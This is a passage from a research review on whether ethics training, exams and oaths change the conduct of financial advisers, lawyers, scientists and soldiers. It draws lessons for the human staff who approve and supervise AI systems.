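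The exam also mixed ethics with a lot of law. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline*, which sets out the 2010 version, assigns 30 of the 50 questions to securities law, such as who must register with whom. The other 20 cover ethical practices and duties to clients, including fairly concrete matters such as excessive trading, insider trading and borrowing money from a client. Candidates therefore got at least as much legal training as ethics training, as this report uses those terms, and this study can't show which of the two helped.

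People who passed before 2010 also did so before or during the financial crisis and its aftermath, and may have drawn their own lessons from it. The controls for experience don't remove that difference. The higher pass mark after 2010 is less of a concern, because a harder exam should, if anything, have kept out more weak candidates and made the newer group look better.

Everyone in the comparison had studied some ethics, so the study shows what happened when rules and ethics fell from 80% of an exam to 50%, but not how people would have behaved if they had studied none. It also didn't measure the quality of the advice, and Sutherland accepts that the extra technical questions may have led advisers to make better recommendations. An employer choosing between ethics and AI literacy for its overseers faces the same trade-off, and would need to count mistakes as well as misconduct. The regulators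 did not go back to the old balance. NASAA's *Series 66 Test Specifications* (2016) gives rules and ethics 45% of the exam.

### Leaving a firm in trouble

In 2016, the public learned that staff at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. Many investment advisers left the bank, and those who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave, according to Sutherland.

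The pattern held more widely, and it began before the scandals became public. Walsh, in *Can ethics be taught?*, reports that advisers who had passed the older exam were 6.5% more likely to leave firms that were heading for a major scandal. If 100 in every 1,000 advisers would have left such a firm anyway, about 106 or 107 of those who had passed the older exam would leave. The difference is slight, but it suggests that some advisers, in terms of Rest's scheme, saw the bad practices early and cared enough to act.

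But an employer needs scrupulous overseers to stay. If the most scrupulous member of an approval panel resigns, the panel will review the next system without her. The study did not measure whether these advisers complained before leaving, or whether anyone listened. Firms also influenced their advisers. Where misconduct was common, the version of the exam an adviser had passed made less difference to her conduct.

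This may be partly because the penalties for misconduct are too light. Egan and colleagues found that firms often fire advisers for misconduct. But as the political scientist Henry Farrell notes, many then find jobs at other firms. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) reports that these new employers tend to pay less and have worse misconduct records.

### Lawyers and the bar exam

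Nearly every American state requires lawyers to pass a general bar exam and a separate ethics exam, the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination. The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE)* describes the ethics exam as 60 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as confidentiality, conflicts of interest and looking after clients' money. The exam's stated purpose is to measure knowledge of the profession's standards. If such credentials improve conduct, the improvement should appear in lawyers' disciplinary records.

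Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, studied four small states that, until the 1980s, each let graduates of one law school practise there without taking the bar exam. Rozema compared graduates licensed before and after the states abolished this privilege, and used lawyers in nearby states with unchanged rules to account for general trends.

The bar exam made no clear difference to the share of lawyers whom states publicly sanctioned in the first ten years of their careers. That share was 1.7% without the exam and between 0.8% and 2.0% with it, according to the conclusion reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021). After 25 years, the estimated shares were 5.1% without the exam and 3.9% with it.

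As with the investment advisers, the reduction is about a quarter in relative terms but small in absolute terms. About 83 lawyers would have to meet the new requirements to prevent one public sanction in 25 years. The similarity between the two results is probably a coincidence, since the exams, professions and measures of misconduct were all different.

It's hard to know what caused the difference. The states changed other requirements at around the same time, including an added ethics exam and new rules on applicants with criminal convictions, so Rozema can estimate only the effect of the whole package. The timing is also odd if lawyers behaved better because of what they had studied. The effect should then be largest soon after the exam, while they still remember the material, but it took more than a decade to appear. The effects of the police courses described earlier faded within months.

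Part of the explanation may be that new lawyers are seldom sanctioned. Karp (2020), a law graduate who campaigned for changes to licensing during the pandemic, reported that Illinois lawyers in their first five years made up about an eighth of the profession from 2011 to 2018 but received fewer than 3% of the sanctions. With so few early cases, a modest benefit would be very hard to detect.

Karp also compared states, which set different pass marks for the ethics exam. If the exam protects the public, states with higher pass marks should have fewer complaints and sanctions per lawyer. Karp found no such relationship in data for 2014 to 2018, excluding 2017. But a state that is strict about admission may also be strict about discipline, and would then punish more lawyers even if they behaved better. The pass marks also vary only from 75 to 86, on a scale from 50 to 150, so the comparison provides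 little evidence about the effect of having an ethics exam at all.

Comparisons of states over time are more favourable to ethics requirements. The introduction of the ethics exam is associated with about 20% less misconduct, and each extra hour of compulsory ethics classes a year with about 10% fewer charges. The second figure is hard to believe, because it would be a far larger effect for the time spent than any course achieved in the randomised trials. It also depends on strong assumptions about why some states require more hours than others. A state might well add hours after a run of scandals, when the number of charges was likely to fall anyway.

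### Can a test pick out the people who will misbehave?

Lawyers' records are also useful for studying screening, because bar authorities collect so much information about applicants. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) found that California lawyers with lower bar exam scores were more likely to be disciplined during their careers. They concluded that a lower pass mark would probably lead to more misconduct. However, they had to estimate scores from the law schools that lawyers had attended. Graduates of less prestigious schools more often work alone or in small firms, where they have less help with tasks such as returning clients' calls, and this may explain some of the difference in discipline.

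The ethics exam may measure much the same thing as the general bar exam. The Bar Examiner reports that ethics exam scores strongly predict general bar exam scores, so someone who does well on the ethics exam may just be good at studying for exams. The same could be true of someone who earns a certificate in AI governance.

Even a good predictor would be of little use when misconduct is rare. LSAC's *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline* followed 6,159 people who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992. Several facts on their application forms were associated with a higher risk of discipline, including poor grades, unpaid debts and traffic violations. But only about 2.5% of these lawyers were disciplined. If defaulting on a student loan doubles the risk, the defaulter's risk is still only 5%. A state that turned away 100 such applicants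 would keep out 5 who would later have been disciplined and 95 who wouldn't.

American bar authorities screen for character anyway. Levin writes in *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (2014) that the premise behind this screening, that an applicant's history helps predict who will be trustworthy, is largely untested. An employer who used a questionnaire to pick ethical overseers would have the same difficulty predicting a rare outcome, unless bad decisions are much more common among overseers than discipline is among lawyers. Bad decisions may be that common if the ones that matter are missed warnings rather than thefts. But then the employer would do better to test candidates on realistic requests, some of them harmful, and see which ones they refuse.

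### The Dutch bankers' oath

People learn very little from taking an oath, and it screens out only those who refuse to take it. If an oath improves conduct, it must do so by reminding people of their duties or by giving them something to lose if they break it.

Since 2015, everyone who works at a Dutch bank has had to swear or promise to act with integrity, weigh the interests of everyone involved and put the customer's first. The oath came with disciplinary rules, and employees who break them can be fined or temporarily banned from banking.

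The oath's effect is hard to evaluate because it reached the whole workforce at about the same time, leaving no Dutch bankers without it for comparison. Any improvement since could also be due to the disciplinary rules or to the reforms that followed the financial crisis. An experiment can avoid this problem by reminding only some bankers of their oath, but it measures the effect of the reminder, and a bank could give its staff reminders without an oath.

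Experiments with members of the public suggest that the wording and timing of a promise matter. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first made one of 21 promises to be honest. Ten of the promises raised honest reporting significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. The experts the researchers consulted could not predict which promises would work best.

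These players made their promise just before they had the chance to cheat, while a banker may have sworn the oath years earlier. An approver could come closer to the experiment's conditions by signing a specific statement with each decision, such as "I have read the test results for elderly patients." Having to sign might lead her to go back and read them. But a supervisor who had to sign such a statement for each of a hundred requests a day would soon stop reading the statement.

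### The conduct of ethics professors

If studying ethics makes people behave better, professors of ethics should behave very well. Eric Schwitzgebel, who also worked on the study of students' meat purchases, has spent years checking whether they do.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors in the United States, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They asked about everyday matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they also checked what people did, for example by looking up voting records and sending emails that appeared to come from students.

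The ethicists had stricter opinions on some questions, but they did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any of them. The gap was widest on meat, where about 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields.

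In an earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel found that fairly obscure ethics books, which mainly professors and advanced students borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy. A missing book is not necessarily stolen, and the borrower may not have been an ethicist, but the finding gives no evidence that ethicists are more honest.

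Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries (*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors: A Replication-Extension in German-Speaking Countries*, 2019). They too found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists had stricter views and reported eating less meat.

The ethicists chose their field, so the comparison can't prove that studying ethics has no effect. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are more drawn to the subject, and would have behaved worse without it. Most of the measures also concern private life, such as keeping in touch with one's mother, and an ethicist who does badly on them might still be excellent on an approval panel. But if twenty years of reading and teaching ethics has no visible effect on conduct in general, an employer has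 no reason to expect one from a course for overseers that lasts a few days at most.

This needn't contradict the finding that students bought less meat after one class. Unlike those students, the ethicists had settled habits and had already heard the arguments. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, in which case learning more about what is right will mostly change their opinions rather than their conduct. That would also help explain why the older adviser exam did so little at firms where misconduct was common.

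### Research ethics committees

Among professionals who receive ethics training, members of research ethics committees do the work most like approving an AI system for deployment. They read the plan for a study before it begins, judge whether the risks to its subjects are acceptable, and approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes. Many institutions require members to take a course. In the United States, where these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), the staff who run them can take an exam to become a Certified IRB Professional.

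Most research on these committees has not compared the rulings of trained and untrained members, which would be the obvious test of training. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, covers 43 studies of American committees, which mainly described who sat on them, how they worked, how long they took and how far their rulings differed. An employer can't learn from such studies, or from the pilot course for European committee members described earlier, whether training members made anyone safer.

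When several committees review the same study, one may approve it quickly while another demands extensive changes. At least some of them must be making mistakes or applying different standards, even though their members have experience and usually some training. If a course made their rulings more alike, that alone would not show that the rulings had improved, because the course might have taught every committee to object to the same harmless consent form.

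## Ethics and law-of-war training for soldiers

Every year the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and other organisations train hundreds of thousands of soldiers and fighters in the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Yet few researchers have measured whether this training changes what soldiers do, according to Andrew Bell, a political scientist who has studied the question for the ICRC. Armies usually teach ethics alongside the law, and most studies can't separate the effects of the two.

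Some soldiers will oversee AI systems, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for training in line with the law of war. None of the studies below followed soldiers who use AI to choose targets. But soldiers, like many civilian overseers, sometimes have to hold back or object when the people around them want to go ahead.

### A 90-minute session in Iraq

In late 2007 the general commanding a US-led division in Iraq ordered ethics training for all its soldiers. Army surveys in 2006 and 2007 had found that 13 to 14% of soldiers in Iraq admitted to needlessly damaging private property, and that fewer than half said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the training in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

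The session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed short clips from war films and held a discussion after each one. In a scene from *Platoon*, soldiers search a village just after a battle. In another, from *Black Hawk Down*, soldiers have to decide whether a child is an enemy fighter. Other clips introduced looting, the rules of engagement (orders on when soldiers may use force) and the reporting of violations.

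Soldiers had complained that ordinary slide briefings didn't work and had asked to hear from their own leaders. So senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, until the training reached everyone. A script kept the main points the same, but leaders could connect them to whatever their unit was dealing with that week.

In August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month tour, 397 soldiers answered a survey. Three to four months after the training, the researchers surveyed a new random sample of 421. Both surveys were anonymous and asked about conduct over roughly the previous three months.

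| What soldiers reported | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Needlessly damaged private property | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Faced ethical situations without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% | Yes |
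| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent one | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |

If the samples were representative, about 300 fewer soldiers in the brigade were needlessly damaging property. But more than a third of soldiers still didn't say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

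The answers about intervening are the most relevant to oversight. Before the training, 34 soldiers said they had seen a comrade mistreat someone, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. Afterwards, 12 said they had seen mistreatment and 12 said they had stopped it. Witnesses may have become more willing to intervene, but the numbers are very small, and the soldiers who saw mistreatment may not all be the ones who stopped it.

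### Other explanations for the change

These are large effects for about an hour of film clips. Converted to the scale used earlier, the change in property damage is a *d* of about 0.6 and the change in willingness to report mistreatment is about 0.5, whereas the three-day police course in Mexico City had an effect of 0.21 on recorded conduct. Either the session in Iraq was unusually good or something else contributed.

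The whole division took the training, so Warner and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. In a before-and-after study, a return to normal after an unusually bad period can look like an effect of the training. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the brigade's figure for property damage before the course, 13.6%, almost matched the figure for US soldiers across Iraq.

The war itself is a bigger problem. Violence in Iraq fell steeply between August 2007 and the spring of 2008, and a soldier who gets into fewer firefights has less cause for anger and fewer doors to kick in. The researchers point out that the second sample had seen at least as much combat as the first. But the combat questions covered the whole deployment, which by then had lasted about three times as long. In the first sample, 50% had come under attack or ambush and 28% had searched buildings. In the second,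 the figures were 51% and 27%. If seven more months in Iraq added almost nothing to these totals, those months may have been much quieter. (It is also possible that the same soldiers kept doing the dangerous jobs.)

Warner and colleagues do answer a related objection, that soldiers might behave better as a tour goes on. Among all the soldiers in the 2007 survey, those who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade, so by that pattern the brigade should have got worse. This is a fair reply, but the survey compared soldiers at different stages of their tours during the same summer, so it can't show what happens when the fighting dies down.

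Soldiers were also reporting on their own conduct. The researchers think dishonest answers are unlikely to explain the change, because both surveys were equally anonymous. But soldiers still knew which answer their commanders wanted, because every leader from the general down had just told them. Some details support the study's finding. The survey asked about damage "when it was not necessary", so a course that made soldiers stricter about what was necessary should have led more of them to report it. Reports of mistreatment by comrades, which soldiers can make without admitting any wrongdoing of their own, also fell by two thirds.

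Even if the improvement was real and not caused by the war, it could be due more to the general's visible interest than to anything soldiers learned. The people who write soldiers' evaluations and can punish them had told them that mistreating civilians mattered. Warner and colleagues credit the leaders' discussions rather than the choice of films. The same session might therefore be much less effective if an employer hired an outside trainer to run it, and a manager might get nearly the same benefit by just saying the same things at a team meeting.

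Surveys of brigades in other divisions over the same months would have shown how much soldiers' conduct improved without the training or the general's interest, though they wouldn't have separated the effects of the two.

### Combat exposure and misconduct

Among the 421 soldiers in the second survey, Warner and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of misconduct was how much combat a soldier had seen. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored an average of 19.1 for combat exposure, on a scale up to 45, and the rest averaged 8.2. Each extra point was associated with roughly 7% higher odds of having damaged property or hit someone needlessly, so the gap between the two groups corresponds to about twice the odds.

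Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating non-combatants, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other factors. All these estimates are rough because only 28 soldiers admitted to mistreatment.

Part of the link with combat must come from opportunity, because soldiers who stay on the base meet few civilians. Anger and fear may explain much of the rest. The analysis can't show whether combat matters more than training, since 96% of these soldiers had taken the course.

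### Four years at West Point and shorter courses

A longer education might have effects that a 90-minute session can't. Bell's *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (2022) compared future officers at West Point, a four-year, full-time academy, with cadets who train part-time while studying at ordinary universities. A summary of the research for the ICRC adds a third group, from a three-month officer school. In all, 1,126 trainees answered questions at either the start or the end of their training.

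To answer the questions, they had to choose between military success, their own soldiers' safety and civilians' safety. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* gives the example of an enemy outpost next to a family's house. An air strike would destroy the outpost without risking any soldiers, but might kill the family. Sending troops in would spare the family at greater risk to the troops. Doing nothing would keep everyone safe for now but leave the outpost standing.

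| View | West Point cadets, by the end | Part-time cadets, by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a civilian is justifiable if the mission requires it | Less agreement | Less agreement, but a smaller change |
| Killing a civilian is justifiable to save a soldier | From agreement to disagreement | No change |
| I would risk my unit's safety to limit accidental civilian deaths | More agreement | Little or no change |

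The three-month school also had little or no effect on trainees' willingness to put their own unit at risk. So the less intensive courses changed trainees' minds about giving up a military objective, but hardly changed their minds about endangering their unit. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, the full report on this research, likewise describes concern for one's own side as working against restraint.

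West Point's results look much better, but its cadets chose to go there. First-year cadets in the full-time and part-time programmes had similar backgrounds and gave similar answers, so West Point doesn't seem to have admitted people who already cared more about civilians. But someone who signs up for four years of military life may be readier to absorb the army's values than a student who trains part-time, and a survey on arrival wouldn't detect that. The first-year and final-year answers also came from different people, and cadets who disliked the academy's values may have left before their final year. Growing up is a less likely explanation, because civilian students' answers stayed about the same over their time at university.

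It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to teaching. West Point cadets take more law classes, but these didn't appear to explain the shift. Bell emphasises intensive socialisation, meaning years of living among people who reward some kinds of behaviour and punish others. In interviews, West Point graduates mentioned simulations, discussions of leaders' real problems and conversations with combat veterans. An employer could copy those, but not the four years of communal life, which cost more than $600,000 per cadet in today's money.

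People's existing values may matter too. Bell, Gift and Monten found that Democrats and Republicans differ in their views on the use of force in combat, and they attribute this to the two groups' moral values.

### What veterans said about their leaders

For evidence closer to actual conduct, Bell asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led their units. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than officers from the shorter programmes. The two groups enforced other rules about equally, so West Point graduates weren't just stricter in general. West Point graduates also seemed to put more emphasis on ethical values and on protecting civilians, but Bell acknowledges in a footnote that these two differences were not statistically significant.

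Units whose leaders stressed that protecting civilians was right, or part of being an American soldier, were much more likely to have made it a priority. This held after Bell adjusted for discipline, morale, enemy threat, time under fire and other factors. But the same veterans reported both what their leaders stressed and what their units prioritized, and someone who is proud of their unit will tend to answer both questions favorably. Their answers about priorities are also opinions, not a count of civilians harmed or spared.

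Bell has since added data on US Army prosecutions. In 2026, the evidence that legal and ethical norms affect conduct on the battlefield was still "limited", according to the description of Bell's talk at Stanford University, *Can Law and Ethics Limit Harm to Civilians in War?*

### Rules, orders and identity

The ICRC has changed its position on whether to appeal to soldiers' morals. *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, its 2004 study of fighters in several conflicts, found that people can know the rules, agree with them and still break them. Fighters conform to their group, obey their superiors and find ways to justify what they do. The study therefore recommended clear orders and strict punishment for disobeying them. It also advised the ICRC to present humanitarian law as a legal and political matter, not a moral one, on the grounds that soldiers were too dependent on their group to act as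 independent moral agents.

In 2014 the legal scholar Dale Stephens criticised this advice, arguing that the law leaves many decisions to judgement. For example, commanders must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No order can specify in advance how much harm is excessive, so an officer has to use moral judgement to apply the rule at all. A human overseer of an AI system who is instructed to refuse "unreasonable" risks has to do the same.

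*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), the ICRC's next major study, covered armies and less formal armed groups. It still supported laws, orders and regulations, but concluded that restraint is more lasting and reliable when it is part of a soldier's identity ("we don't do that") than when the soldier thinks only that an act is illegal. It also drew attention to informal influences, such as the sergeants who spend every day with junior soldiers.

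For *What Are the Roots of Restraint?*, Bell surveyed soldiers in Australia and the Philippines. Bell concludes that a mixture of briefings, discussions, case studies and field exercises works best. That conclusion is about how well soldiers adopt norms of restraint, not how they behave in combat.

*Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* (2015) says researchers now know that spreading knowledge of the law of war isn't enough. It traces states' duty to train their troops in that law to an old assumption that teaching it would help prevent violations.

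Soldiers who know the law of war can still break it. In 2020, an Australian inquiry reported credible evidence of 23 incidents in which special forces in Afghanistan had unlawfully killed prisoners or other people who were not fighting, or had others kill them. Nobody involved claimed to have thought this was legal. Some soldiers knew the rules well enough to fake compliance, carrying spare weapons to place beside bodies so that the dead would look like fighters in photographs.

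The inquiry also shows the danger of relying on group identity. These soldiers had a very strong one, but some came to see the rules as an obstacle to the mission and to their own safety. An appeal to "who we are" works only if the group's idea of itself includes restraint. A company that encourages its AI overseers to feel like an elite team could have a milder version of the same problem if the team takes pride in shipping products fast.

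Other violations don't involve bad motives. When a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, its crew believed they were firing at a different building, which insurgents had taken over. Military investigators found that the crew had failed to use their judgement when what they saw didn't match the description they had been given. Better knowledge of the law probably wouldn't have saved the patients. The crew needed the habit of stopping when the facts don't fit, and the officers who approved the Minab strike may have needed it too.

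### Reminders and conflicting duties

Most US soldiers know they must disobey clearly unlawful orders, but fewer say they would refuse specific ones. In a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty troops, 80% understood this duty (UMass Amherst, 2025). *Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Carpenter and Santoso, 2025) reports that only between a third and a half would refuse specific orders to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city.

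Telling troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their stated willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. The order of the questions had a larger effect. When the nuclear question came first, 69% said they would drop the bomb, compared with 56% when troops had already answered questions about the duty to disobey.

This fits the experiments on honesty promises. But these soldiers only said what they would do, minutes after the prompt and with no officer pressuring them, and the questions were about atrocious orders. We can't tell whether the prompts helped soldiers recognise unlawful orders or just made them more willing to refuse any order, and a soldier who refuses a lawful one can face a court martial.

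The example of other soldiers may also help. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases of disobedience and found that when some soldiers refuse an illegal order, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same.

Training can also teach duties that conflict. After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States rebuilt the country's army and taught its soldiers both to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders. The working paper *Mixed Messages* (Joyce, 2021) describes a survey experiment in which Liberian soldiers heard about a political leader who orders the army to put down protests by force. Hearing this made them less willing to choose between the two principles and more concerned with keeping the army united.

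Soldiers with more American training supported both principles most strongly when the two did not conflict. When the scenario made them conflict, these soldiers became less willing to put human rights first, and their support for democratic norms fell more than other soldiers' did. These results are preliminary, and the training was not randomly assigned. Still, many employers create a similar conflict when they tell overseers to protect the public and also to support the launch schedule. Joyce's results suggest that a course should teach which duty comes first and have people practise cases where the two conflict.

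### Practice under stress

Most ethics teaching takes place in a classroom with rested people. In a study reported in 2001, Norwegian researchers kept 44 officer cadets awake for most of a week, then ordered them to attack a camp in poor light. The cadets expected the targets to be dummies, but they were people, who began to move around before the order to fire. The instructors had secretly disabled the rifles.

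| What the cadet did | Number |
|---|---|
| Tried to fire, and had noticed nothing unusual | 15 |
| Tried to fire despite noticing something unusual | 11 |
| Realised the targets were alive and held fire, but didn't warn the others | 15 |
| Realised the targets were alive, held fire and tried to warn the others | 1 |
| Held fire without realising the targets were alive | 2 |

In Rest's terms, 15 cadets failed at the first step because they didn't notice the problem. Another 15 noticed it and made the right decision for themselves, but let their comrades go on trying to shoot. Lectures on right and wrong would have been little use to either group. The cadets were also tired, under orders and in a drill they assumed was safe, so they may have trusted the instructors as a programmer trusts an agent that has never caused trouble.

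In later research with Norwegian cadets, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) found that many who reasoned from moral principles when rested relied more on rules when exhausted. They didn't become significantly more selfish. This is a good argument for putting moral thinking into simple rules beforehand, so that tired people have sound rules to follow.

Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, argue that soldiers should practise moral decisions during tough field exercises. Stress narrows attention and makes people rely more on emotion and habit, so a skill practised only at a desk may fail them in the field. Earlier surveys of American troops in Iraq found that about 80% had received training on how to treat non-combatants, yet about a quarter had faced situations in which they weren't sure what to do.

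Before sending troops to Afghanistan, Canada included ethical problems in a three-week exercise called Maple Guardian. Soldiers on patrol might come across a woman being beaten or hear that Afghan police were stealing. The organizers watched whether soldiers responded and whether the report passed up through every level of command. If it didn't, they could repeat the incident, add another or stop the exercise to talk to the leaders. Testing the whole chain matters in AI oversight too, because a supervisor's warning has no effect if her manager deletes it.

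Thompson and Jetly make an argument rather than report a trial, and they give no figures on whether Maple Guardian changed anyone's conduct. They also warn that greater moral awareness could make some soldiers more vulnerable to distress, at least at first. The closest thing to a test is the Chicago police trial, in which practice on realistic scenes changed conduct, though that course wasn't about ethics.

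### A Swiss course in moral decisions

Classroom training may be good enough for decisions that allow time to think. Seiler, Fischer and Voegtli (2011), in *Developing Moral Decision-Making Competence*, tested a five-day course on 46 officers at the Swiss Military Academy, with 86 other officers as a comparison group. The course based its dilemmas on the experience of Swiss personnel on missions. Officers worked through a dilemma alone with a set of guiding questions, then discussed it in a small group, agreed on the best solution and presented it to the other groups.

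Before and after the course, officers wrote short essays on how they would resolve two dilemmas. Independent raters found clear improvements in how they reasoned and in what they took into account. Six months later, the 20 officers who took a further test had lost some of the gain but still did better than before the course.

The researchers didn't assign officers at random, and the comparison group was about three years older. More than half of the trained officers also missed the final test, and those who took it may have been the most motivated. Officers earned higher marks on the essays for using the method the course had taught, which can make any course look effective.

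An essay is a poor measure of how a soldier behaves on patrol. Writing one is much closer to the work of someone who approves AI systems, who reads a file, weighs different people's interests and writes down a decision. The officers were experienced at solving military problems, but before the course they had approached moral ones without a clear structure. Approval panels might have the same weakness, and a list of guiding questions would be an easy remedy to try.

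General education may not be enough to improve moral reasoning. A 2020 study of 132 senior students at the US National Defense University found that a semester there made no difference to how they reasoned about moral problems.

### What carries over to civilian overseers

The leader's role is probably the easiest part of this training to copy for AI overseers. A manager could review last month's requests from an AI agent with her team and say which ones she would have wanted them to refuse, even if that meant missing a deadline. The Iraq study and Bell's surveys both suggest that this would do more than the same discussion with an outsider, although neither proves it. The manager would also be giving her team permission to refuse, which an outside trainer can't do.

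Simple rules should carry over to AI oversight too, especially to supervising agents. A supervisor reviewing her ninetieth request of the afternoon is less tired than a cadet after five nights without sleep, but she is too tired to balance competing values. She can still apply a rule such as "Never send patient data to a new address without a second approval." The rule won't cover situations nobody foresaw, so she also needs a way to pass unusual cases to somebody with more time.

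Soldiers and AI overseers both face pressure from above, but an employer can remove much more of it than an army can. An army needs obedience, so much of the pressure has to stay, which is one reason it makes sense to train soldiers to resist it. Refusing is part of an AI overseer's job, and a company that finds its overseers afraid to refuse can change their targets or have them report to someone outside the product team.

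Other parts of the military evidence apply less well to overseers of AI systems. The Iraq course was largely about fear, rage and grief in soldiers whose friends were dying. Overseers are more likely to be bored, and they rarely see the people they might harm, so they would learn little from films about losing control in a village. Hardly any employer can shape its staff's identity as West Point does, so the null results for shorter courses are a better guide to what a few days of training could achieve.

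Those null results concerned risks to a soldier's own unit. The civilian equivalent might be a refusal that makes colleagues lose their bonuses or their project. If overseers resemble the part-time cadets, a short course could make them more willing to sacrifice the company's goals but not their teammates' interests. The analogy is loose, because losing a bonus is very different from losing a friend.

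Loyalty to comrades may be the biggest difference between soldiering and supervising AI agents. In surveys of Canadian troops in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010, soldiers said they were more willing to stop comrades who mistreated non-combatants than to report them. Between 85% and 97% of each task force said they might or would step in, while between 73% and 92% said they might or would report them. A supervisor who halts an AI agent betrays nobody, but a member of an approval panel may be a close colleague of the people who built the system, and voting against their work could feel much more like informing on a friend.

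## Evidence that ethics training can make conduct worse

Most of the courses described so far helped a little or made no measurable difference, but in a few studies people did worse after instruction. Employers have a reason to take these results seriously, because a company that has just paid for a course is unlikely to check whether it did harm.

### Research ethics courses

The best-known warning comes from Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010), *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*. They contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 research universities and medical schools, and 40 enrolled their existing courses. Between 2005 and 2007, 173 people from those courses took a test of how they would handle ethical problems in research.

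The courses didn't improve people's decisions, and decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, got worse. People became more aware of the situation and of their own motives, but less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives. They also endorsed deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility more than before. Seeking help less would be especially bad for an AI overseer, who often needs to pass an unclear request to someone who knows more.

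A few incompetent teachers probably don't explain these results, since instructors who volunteer a course for testing tend to think well of it. But nobody assigned students to the courses at random, and there were so many outcomes that one or two could have fallen by chance. The test also gave credit for strategies like those taught in Mumford and Connelly's own course, and both were among the researchers, so it may have favoured their approach. Finally, it measured whether people picked deceptive answers, not whether they actually deceived anyone.

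A survey of American scientists comes closer to measuring conduct, though it covers only what people admitted. In *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007), Melissa Anderson of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed a 2002 survey of researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Responses came from 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists, about half of those who could be reached. The team compared trained and untrained respondents on eight kinds of problematic behaviour.

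Early-career scientists who had taken ethics training were more likely to report problems in the way they handled data. But mid-career scientists who had taken both separate ethics courses and ethics lessons within other courses were less likely to report problems with policies, the use of funds and cutting corners.

The harmful result could easily be due to chance. Eight kinds of behaviour at two career stages make at least 16 comparisons, and if training had no effect, we would still expect about one to be significant at the 5% level.

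The link between training and misconduct could also reflect where training happens. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for scientists' disciplines, but an individual department may send all its young researchers on a course after a scandal. Early-career scientists without training were also unusual. Only 15% had never had any ethics training, compared with a third of mid-career scientists, according to LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007).

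Trained people may also report more of their own misconduct because they recognise more of it. Suppose 20% of scientists drop inconvenient results, whether or not they have been trained. If three quarters of the trained offenders recognise this as misconduct and admit it, but only half of the untrained ones do, the survey will record misconduct by 15% of trained scientists and 10% of untrained ones. The course would then appear to raise the odds of misconduct by about 60%, even though it changed no one's conduct.

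LabOnline mentions the possibility that lessons on misconduct show students how to manipulate data. The survey did not test this. Anderson's conclusion was milder than LabOnline's headline. According to Lab News' *Is ethics education a good thing for scientists?* (2007), she said that instruction had little effect on misconduct, but that training was useful and needed better methods.

Early-career scientists reported less problematic behaviour when their mentors had talked to them about ethics, and more when their mentors had coached them on finances and professional survival. If AI overseers are similar, a senior colleague who explains how to get a product through review could undo much of what they learned in class. This is an inference, and the coaching may not have caused the behaviour, because ambitious scientists may have sought out mentors who offered it.

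### Moral licensing

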